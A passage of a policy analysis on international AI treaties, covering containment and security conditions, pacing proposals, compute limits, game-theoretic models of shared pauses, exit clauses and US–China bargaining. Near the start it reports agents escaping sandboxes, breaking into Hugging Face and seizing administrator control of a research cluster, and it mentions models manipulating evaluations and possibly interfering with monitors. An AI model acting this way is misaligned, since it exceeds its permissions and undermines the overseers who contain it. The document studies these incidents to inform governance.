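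OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI made the connection (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A treaty body that relied on developers to report escapes would have learned of this one late. A treaty body should therefore also take reports from victims and have the power to ask every developer whether its systems were involved.

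OpenAI is the main source for why the isolation failed, and it says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, which a treaty inspector would need to examine. Similar failures have happened elsewhere. The Decoder cites METR's reports of agents escaping sandboxes at Anthropic and of dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

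The case is strong evidence against isolation that depends on software, but weaker evidence against SL5, because OpenAI's sandboxes could reach a service that was connected to the internet and the SL5 draft forbids all outside connections. An inspector enforcing that rule would have found the violation by tracing the site's cables, without having to find the unknown flaws.

A sealed network would have solved only part of the problem, because the agents also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents that did this behind an SL5 barrier could still interfere with experiments, or perhaps with the systems monitoring the agents. A containment condition would therefore have to require barriers inside the site as well as around it.

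The agents' behavior also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A barrier is far more likely to hold against one attack a year than against a hundred. So inspectors cannot judge containment entirely separately from the model's behavior, even though the condition was supposed to avoid the need to assess behavior.

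### How much the condition would still achieve

Supporters of a containment condition can reply that it doesn't have to prove safety to be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kestrel has a 4% chance of causing a disaster through theft, 2% through escape and 4% through approved use, or about 10% in all. If security removes nine-tenths of the first risk and half of the second, the total falls to 0.4 + 1 + 4, or 5.4%. The condition would then cut the risk by almost half, and governments can mostly check it today.

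The improvement could disappear if governments took the security certificate as proof that Kestrel was safe and so approved twice as much use. With the same figures, the risk from approved use would double to 8%, and the total would return to 9.4%. The certificate should therefore state what it covers, namely that the weights are protected and the system is contained to a named standard.

The inspections would also give governments practice. Medicines regulators needed two decades to rely on each other's factory inspections, so governments that expect to need AI inspectors have reason to start early. They could begin by checking entrances and cables and counting chips, and learn how to protect secrets and settle disputes before they had to argue about how a model is likely to behave. Several of these checks would also help enforce a compute threshold.

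This is a good reason to require security in any agreement, but a weaker one to require nothing else. Thiergart and colleagues name an AI company approaching fully automated research as a primary use for SL5. Kestrel is very good at AI research, so its developer could meet every security requirement, never release the model, and still use it to build a more capable successor. Rivals could not see the work inside the sealed building, and a security requirement alone would not limit how fast it went.

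## Limits on the pace of development while safety cannot be shown

A developer using Kestrel to build Kestrel's successor inside a sealed building could work as fast as its chips allowed. Pacing proposals would limit that speed by slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so a developer could comply without proving that its models are safe. Leaders of several AI companies endorsed pacing in 2026 but have not settled how to do it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing would involve, so opponents accuse its supporters of aims they don't hold.

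### The companies' calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May. In March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later they could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a company stopping alone would mostly change who led.

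Anthropic noted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but did not propose terms for any of these. It expected cheating to be harder to detect than under nuclear treaties, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked for the ability to brake rather than for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

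Amodei went further in September and asked companies to slow down immediately. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

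Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This argument for delay depends on researchers learning enough in that time.

### Four levels of international agreement

Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He sets out four levels of international agreement, from bans on narrow dangerous uses to full pacing. The table shows what inspectors would have to measure at each level and who could plausibly do it.

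| Level | What to measure | Who could check | Is it a safety condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on narrow dangerous uses | Whether anyone uses AI for the banned purpose | Intelligence agencies and victims, often afterwards | No |
| Shared tests before release | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Testing institutes with access to the model | Yes, if a bad result blocks release |
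| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Which models do AI research, and from what date | Evaluators who can read company records | No, if only time has to pass |
| Full pacing | The growth of capabilities, or of the compute behind them | Evaluators in companies and inspectors at data centres | Only if going faster requires evidence of safety |

The first two levels require the least work from a rival's inspectors, but they would hardly slow Kestrel's developer, which could keep the model in-house and use it for research. The third level covers that use, but inspectors would need access to a company's internal records, which rival governments are unlikely to grant each other soon.

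Full pacing also needs an agreed measure of progress. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Under a treaty that allowed 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic could have cited the lowest estimate as evidence that it had complied, and a rival could have cited the highest as evidence that it had not.

Amodei's definition of pacing could include a safety condition. He writes that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. The rule limits only the pace of development if evaluators just check that time has passed, but if they can hold a model back because its safeguards are inadequate, they have to judge safety and face the difficulties of doing so.

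### A waiting period before AI improves AI

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that states should be free in most areas to set stricter rules than a federal law, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

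The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, according to the text quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If Kestrel's developer finished training on 1 March, a 90-day wait would end on 30 May.

The wait would end on that date even if examiners still doubted that Kestrel was aligned, so its relaxation condition is a date. However, Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. If the agency did so whenever it had doubts about a model, it would in effect be applying a safety condition.

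An advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows development proportionally more as self-improvement gets faster. Suppose a company needs six months to develop each new generation of models, and can do the work only with its newest model. A three-month wait lengthens the cycle from six months to nine. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to four. Real companies would lose less time, because they could keep working with older models during the wait.

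Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated the delay with a more detailed model, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The uncertainty is large, and the assumption about incremental improvements favors a longer delay. If the rule covered only "significantly" more capable systems, a company could try to avoid the wait by dividing a big advance into smaller steps.

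As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if the company kept them up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, while the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Postponing a training run therefore slows development by much less than the length of the postponement, unless the company also slows the research that feeds into it.

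The fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Regulators would have to decide how much improvement in safety matches a given gain in capability, and no accepted scale exists for that.

### Support from OpenAI and resistance in Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported pacing since the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Altman also said that society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". He agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours of its release, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called the idea a hoax.

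In November, President Trump rejected global AI regulation, which fits that response. So far, his administration has been more willing to share information about AI than to slow down American companies.

That reluctance matters even for the domestic part of Amodei's plan, because some agreements among competitors to slow down are legally difficult without government support. There are also substantial objections to slowing down. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that policymakers fear losing the lead to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China is unlikely to accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second.

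### Limits on computing for research

Some supporters of a slowdown think safety evidence should have no part in it for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company proceed once auditors accept its safety case. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

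The first objection is stronger, and it matches the earlier finding that a condition that can't be verified can end up relying on self-reporting. The second depends on where the drafters set the threshold, since a safety condition that applies early would leave more room to stop.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit that auditors could check without evaluating any model. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The company would then shift compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by about a year.

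A rough calculation shows that such a cap delays capability gains but does not stop them. Reducing research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its original level. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, research compute will return to that level after about 13 months. The permitted share would have to keep falling to prevent research from speeding up again.

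Auditors could check a company's total chip-hours with the counting methods described earlier. It would be harder to check whether work was correctly labeled as safety research, because an experiment meant to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable. A company close to its cap would have a reason to label such work safety research.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit that avoids labels. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Satellites can already find sites far smaller than a gigawatt, so both governments could check this without entering a laboratory. But the limit would also hold back ordinary uses of AI, and a company could still devote more of its existing chips to research.

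### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Wagman considers a permanent global limit on the pace of AI development unrealistic and proposes that governments negotiate when to slow down. The United States and China would agree in advance on early warning signs. If these showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached it. The two governments would not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from losing control of AI.

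Some of the signs she suggests would be much easier for a rival to observe than others. An unusual rise in compute use would show up in chip counts and perhaps in power consumption. A sharp gain in biological or cyber skills would show up in tests, if the rival had access to the model. Evidence of the other signs is mostly in company records. These signs are rapid growth in AI doing its own research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and development practices that make increasingly autonomous systems harder for people to follow.

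Governments would probably argue about borderline readings. Two rivals would have opposite interests in how to round a figure like the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic. Graduated limits could help, such as a small slowdown at 1.5 times the old pace and a larger one at twice that pace, because less would then depend on a single reading.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance is the better choice. The design is easier to put into effect than a safety condition, because showing signs of danger takes less proof than showing safety. It does not settle when to lift the limits. If they are lifted once safeguards have caught up, the parties will still have to judge safety.

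### Why a fixed compute limit loosens

A limit on training compute still allows progress if developers learn to do more with each operation. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. After three years, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP does today. After about 4.6 years, a new model within the limit would match the original version of Kestrel, which used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

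The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency doubled each year, the gain over three years would be eightfold, and if it rose tenfold each year, the gain would be a thousandfold. Automated research could raise the rate, while a successful ban on research into better algorithms would lower it.

A fixed compute limit slows development without stopping it, because developers can still improve efficiency. If developers would triple both their compute and their efficiency each year without the limit, effective compute would grow ninefold a year without it and threefold with it. Measured in triplings, the pace would fall by half, from two a year to one.

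A fixed limit would lose its effect on capability as efficiency rose, so the parties would have to keep lowering it to hold capability constant. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. At Kestrel's chip speed, about 320 chips could reach the original limit in 90 days, and about 12 could reach the lowered one. Inspectors who might find a cluster of 320 chips would have almost no chance of finding 12, so the falling limit would become impossible to enforce.

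### What happens when one country slows alone

Growth in computing hardware creates a similar problem even without better algorithms. The economist Li Gan models it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with one leading country and a follower six months behind. Compute doubles every six months in both countries. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The follower advances through its own research and by adopting the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81% of its progress.

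If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model, let u be the ratio of copied progress to own progress when the leader stops. The catch-up time, as a multiple of the original lead, is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

If u is 3.9, which means copying supplies about 80% of progress, the result is 2. A follower that did all its own research would catch up in the original six months.

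Gan also tests rules that a leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing. One rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, requires researchers to use a model from a fixed number of months earlier. This cuts the chance of a catastrophe on the leader's side from 75% to 68%. But the global chance rises from 80% to 87%, because the rule slows the leader late, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. A ceiling on monthly risk, which resembles a safety condition, raises the global chance to 97%. Allocating a constant 5% of compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety lowers the global chance to 41%.

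These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from the other's AI. Without it, the risk is 99% for the race and 86% for the fixed division of compute. Still, the ranking is a reason for caution about enacting a domestic waiting period or safety condition before rivals agree to anything similar. It also supports limits that slow research from the start, like the one Larsen and Dean propose.

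### How long a shared pause can hold

If both countries pause capabilities research and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. In Gan's scenario, a shared 24-month pause cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. However, because both countries keep adding chips, a follower that secretly resumed capabilities research could catch the frozen leader faster the longer the pause had lasted. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

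Gan then asks when obeying is worthwhile. The example gives each country 2.5 units of value if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts, and the cheater falls back to 1.0. With a probability q of timely discovery, obeying pays when

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

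If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32% only if mw is at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. But each country gains 1.5 from a shared pause compared with a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so a country will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 1.5/27 gives a minimum window of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9.

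The table shows how that date moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Last month in which both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
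| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the shared pause safer and so more valuable. Gan's simulation suggests that it cuts the remaining risk by about a third. When Gan applies that cut to the example, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay for more monitoring, and the minimum window falls to 5.4 months.

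Cheaper monitoring helps more. The 31.8-month date is also the end of the model's range, because only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause would remain, about as long as a breakout would take. Gan does not estimate the effect of combining the two changes. Limiting new data centres might also help, since growth in compute shortens the window, but the two governments would then have to verify that limit too.

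The dates depend on invented values for what each government has to gain or lose, and Gan says there is no evidence on which to base some of the most important ones. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the scenario's own, a shared pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart, so its threat to respond isn't believable.

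The minimum monitoring required would leave cheaters worse off on average, but a secret breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared extinction would want that chance to be far lower.

The finding that compute growth shortens the response time is more robust than any of the dates. It applies to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times Gan's baseline, so it would need monitoring that gets cheaper or better over time.

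Estimates of how much time alignment needs differ. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference, and a pause of 18.9 months would fall within that range. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean expect their one-year delay to be too short and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. If researchers still had no accepted way to judge a model when the time ran out, the parties would have to either extend limits that were getting harder to police or let development speed up without evidence that it was safe.

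## Whether an agreement should promise an exit at all

Drafters could try to avoid that choice by never promising that the limits will end. If nobody can yet check a safety condition across borders, as the collapse argument holds for alignment, including one in a treaty will not lift any limits in the year governments sign it. But it could still affect which governments sign, how much companies spend on safety research and how long the limits last.

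### Why governments might sign

Finke notes that some people see the lack of consensus on how a limit would end as a barrier to agreeing on one. Governments will probably revise their views on AI faster than on most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. Finke expects a government without one to be more likely to break the agreement.

A promised exit is a weak reason to sign an agreement if hardly anyone expects to use it. As a rough illustration, suppose a country loses one unit of benefit a year under a limit, and its government discounts future years at 3%. Its total loss from a permanent limit is then about 1/0.03, or 33 units. If there is a 10% chance each year that the parties lift the limit, the expected loss falls to 1/(0.03 + 0.10), or about 8 units. If the chance is only 1% a year, the expected loss is still 25 units.

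The treaties in Finke's survey give mixed evidence on whether the lack of an end date keeps states from joining. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has one. The first has 189 parties. The second has 95 signatories, but no state that owns nuclear weapons has signed it. A government's decision to join seems to depend more on what it would have to give up than on whether the limit ends.

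Both treaties let a party withdraw, but withdrawal frees only that party and does not end the limit for everyone. Most of the evidence that exits attract members is about withdrawal, so it only indirectly supports promising to relax the limit.

The US–Chinese halt proposed by MIRI researchers would attract members in other ways. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. These incentives should work fairly well on countries with few chips. They would do less to attract the United States and China, which would supply most of the benefits. A promised exit is therefore probably most important to these two countries, which the agreement needs more than any others.

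### What developers would pay for

An exit gives companies a commercial reason to show that a more capable model would be safe, which they would not have under a permanent ban. Finke encourages companies to turn the conditions they already set for releasing a model into conditions sufficient to relax an international limit.

The incentive is weaker if one company's success lifts the limit for all. Suppose lifting the limit would be worth $100 billion to the industry, and a $5 billion research programme would raise the chance of lifting it by ten percentage points. The programme would have an expected value of $10 billion to the industry. A company with a fifth of the market would expect to gain only $2 billion, so it would not pay for the programme alone.

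Approving one model at a time would let each company keep more of the gain, but it would also give companies a reason to keep their safety methods secret when other developers may need them. Companies could instead share the cost of safety research, or governments could pay for it, and the exit clause would then matter less.

### Limits that outlast their purpose

A government might keep a limit after the danger has passed, for example to protect established companies from competition. If a treaty states its purpose, opponents of the limit can cite that purpose as a standard, though members can ignore the standard, as the whaling moratorium showed.

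If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted by Finke, bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Another rule lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks such a change would most likely be an outside country gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A treaty without an exit clause could therefore be easier to leave when the AI race was restarting than when researchers had made AI safe, which is a good reason to include some kind of exit clause, even a vague one.

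### Pressure on the condition

The case against an exit starts from the same incentive, because companies that profit from meeting a condition will look for the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose $10 million spent on training a model for a known test raises its score as much as $50 million spent on making the model safer. A company that cares only about approval would spend its whole budget on training for the test, so the treaty would have encouraged research into passing tests instead of research into safety.

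A fixed date avoids this problem but creates others. Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare a larger effort for the day it ends. Everyone who wanted to influence governments would also have a single date to work towards, that of the renewal decision.

The pressure also grows with the value of what the limit forbids. Under the earlier approval rule, p > L/(L + B), a possible loss L of 1,000 units and a benefit B of 10 require a 99% probability of safety. If B rises to 100 while L stays the same, the required probability falls to 91%. So even an honest judge would accept weaker evidence as the expected benefit grew, unless the possible loss had grown as well.

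Supporters of an exit can answer that companies would have money at stake with or without one. If there were no condition to satisfy, companies would lobby governments to repeal the limit or leave the treaty, and they could succeed without meeting any safety standard. This is a good answer if the condition is hard to fake; otherwise, governments can use the clause as a respectable excuse for lifting the limit, a decision they would have had to defend without it.

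### Capabilities that nobody should build

Some people object to an exit even if nobody could abuse it. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. On that view, an agreement should contain no relaxation condition.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for a permanent ban, since it has no provision for lifting its prohibition if biological weapons become safe. But governments that gave up those weapons lost little that their citizens wanted. Many people would want a superintelligent system if they could rely on it, for instance to cure diseases. A permanent ban would deny it to them and to later generations who might know how to control it.

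Evidence might change the minds of some people who want a permanent ban, depending on their reasons. Those who believe superintelligence could never be controlled are making a prediction that better alignment research might prove wrong. But no test result bears on the view that people should not hand over their most important decisions even to a well-behaved machine, because that is a judgment about what is worth having. A treaty could partly satisfy both groups by permanently banning a few named capabilities, such as self-replication without human help, and promising an exit only from its general limit on compute.

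### The long halt and Plan A

MIRI does not ask for a permanent ban. It disagrees with the supporters of Plan A about what should happen before the exit and what evidence should allow it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe.

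*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the plan. The two governments would prohibit rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods. Companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it.

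Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind Plan A, debated the halt with its defenders on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Larsen accepted that a halt might need to last decades but did not think this was certain. Larsen also thought banning AI research would be a mistake, because researchers learn about alignment by studying capable models and using them as assistants. Agreements of this kind often broke down in war games run by Larsen's group, which is a reason to finish the safety research quickly.

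One of the halt's defenders replied that an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research might already be too dangerous to trust. Another expected that a safety team could ask the governing body for more compute if it needed it. Larsen still counted the slowdown in practical safety research as a major point against MIRI's proposal, and thought it fair to describe this as the lack of a good exit plan. The first defender did not think Plan A offered a better exit, and preferred to leave the terms to later officials who would know more.

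A simple calculation shows which facts matter most in this dispute. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of research at the pace possible under a halt, and stronger models would speed that research up. Each year, the agreement may break down, and under continued scaling the stronger models may also cause a disaster. The last two columns give the chance of finishing the research before either happens.

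| Assumptions | Long halt | Continued scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% yearly chance of breakdown, 1% of disaster, research three times as fast | 21% | 54% |
| 1% yearly chance of breakdown, 5% of disaster, research three times as fast | 74% | 54% |
| 5% yearly chance of breakdown, 1% of disaster, research 1.2 times as fast | 21% | 22% |

In the first row, for example, scaling takes ten years, and 0.95^10 × 0.99^10 is about 54%. The inputs are invented, and plausible changes to them reverse the ranking. So two people who want the same outcome can prefer different plans because they disagree about how fragile treaties are or how much research a stronger model can safely do.

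The plans may also become more alike over time. Larsen asked whether a governing body that had begun approving development under MIRI's agreement would simply be running Plan A. The two sides would still differ on what kind of safety case to accept. Larsen thinks evidence that people can control a model, whether or not it is aligned, could justify further scaling. After the Hugging Face break-in, such evidence would probably have to cover more than software controls.

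Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A's safeguard against a breakdown. If the United States broke the deal, China could trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres, which would do China enormous and immediate harm, or it could keep them and race. Destruction would not restore the balance, because the United States could first copy its models and algorithms to another location. China might therefore choose to race, and the United States would have little reason to fear retaliation. Plan A's supporters could reply that the rival already holds a kill switch, which makes retaliation quick and fairly certain to work. That reply addresses China's ability to retaliate, but Forethought doubts that China would want to.

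### China and second place

Plan A assumes that Beijing would agree to a slowdown. Salib and Simon Goldstein doubt that it would accept a deal that left China permanently behind. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, sees an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

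Whether a deal would keep China in second place depends on its form. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. If both countries halved their pace, China would need 14 months to cover the same distance, so it would stay second for longer. Under a fixed cap, China could catch up while American companies waited at the limit, and the lead would be open again at the exit. An exit that raised the limit for everyone at once would suit China better than approvals for single models, which might go to American companies first. But single approvals give companies a better reason to pay for safety research.

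Salib's remedy is for the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China. Suppose China values a deal that keeps it second at 40 units and a continued race at 50, so it refuses the deal. If refusing meant losing 15 units' worth of trade, racing would be worth only 35, and China should accept. But the threat has to be believable, and throttling trade would hurt the United States too.

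Recent American policy makes such a threat harder to believe. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption has already led Washington to loosen its chip controls, and that China does not want the chips it is now allowed to buy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts an outcome between the two.

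A threat might also confirm Beijing's suspicions. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from economic competition, nearly the opposite of Salib's advice. Salib's best answer is that goodwill alone gives the weaker side no reason to accept a lasting disadvantage. But a government that signed because of a threat would have a reason to leave once the threat lost its force.

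Amodei replies that a country would lose little by being in second place. Slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by ABC News, and Cold War missile limits likewise preserved each country's deterrent. An American columnist made a similar comparison in Beijing, pointing out that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the answer was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single anonymous remark, but it suggests why the analogy may not reassure Chinese officials.

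Plan A would let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability, which is more attractive to China than a threat. The United States would have to give up its lead, and Americans disagree about how bad that would be. Larsen considers a superintelligence run by China worse than one run by a democracy but would make concessions that made alignment more likely.

### Who would write the condition

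Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to how safety rules are being set, not to safety rules as such. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he argues that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies want to both set the world's safety standards and decide how fast AI advances, which he calls a cartel.

His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized three firms as bond raters, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them. After 25 years there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

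The companies have tried to shape the rules. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led coalition in June. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

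An exit clause would give such a group more power, because whoever writes the condition decides who can meet it. Suppose an acceptable safety case costs $500 million. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 50% for one that earns $1 billion. Only the largest companies might be able to meet the condition, even though it could still be a sensible response to the danger.

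Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere would have to meet standards written by its competitors. The companies can also answer that they know the most about frontier models. They can point out that Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators and government regulation, and that Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a middle position, in which governments would accept the companies' offer but make the standards legally binding.

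That would address the complaint about companies better than the complaint about a single country, because the United States would still lead the body. A treaty could do more by publishing the qualifications for evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and giving countries without frontier developers a vote on the condition. Some governments would want that vote even if the American rules were excellent, because they object to living under rules they had no part in making.

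### What research could settle

Researchers can study several of the factual disputes before anyone signs a treaty. Larsen's group was trying to survey respected researchers on how the chance of solving alignment grows with each extra year of lead time. Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they fear and which remedies they think most promising. Finke expects contradictory answers today but thinks the survey might reveal some unexpected common ground.

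Such surveys would not settle how long people should wait. Someone who hopes AI will cure a disease they already have may accept a higher risk than someone who thinks mainly about later generations, even if both believe the same forecast. Governments have to choose between these preferences when they set the level of safety an exit clause requires, and they also make that choice if they leave the clause out.
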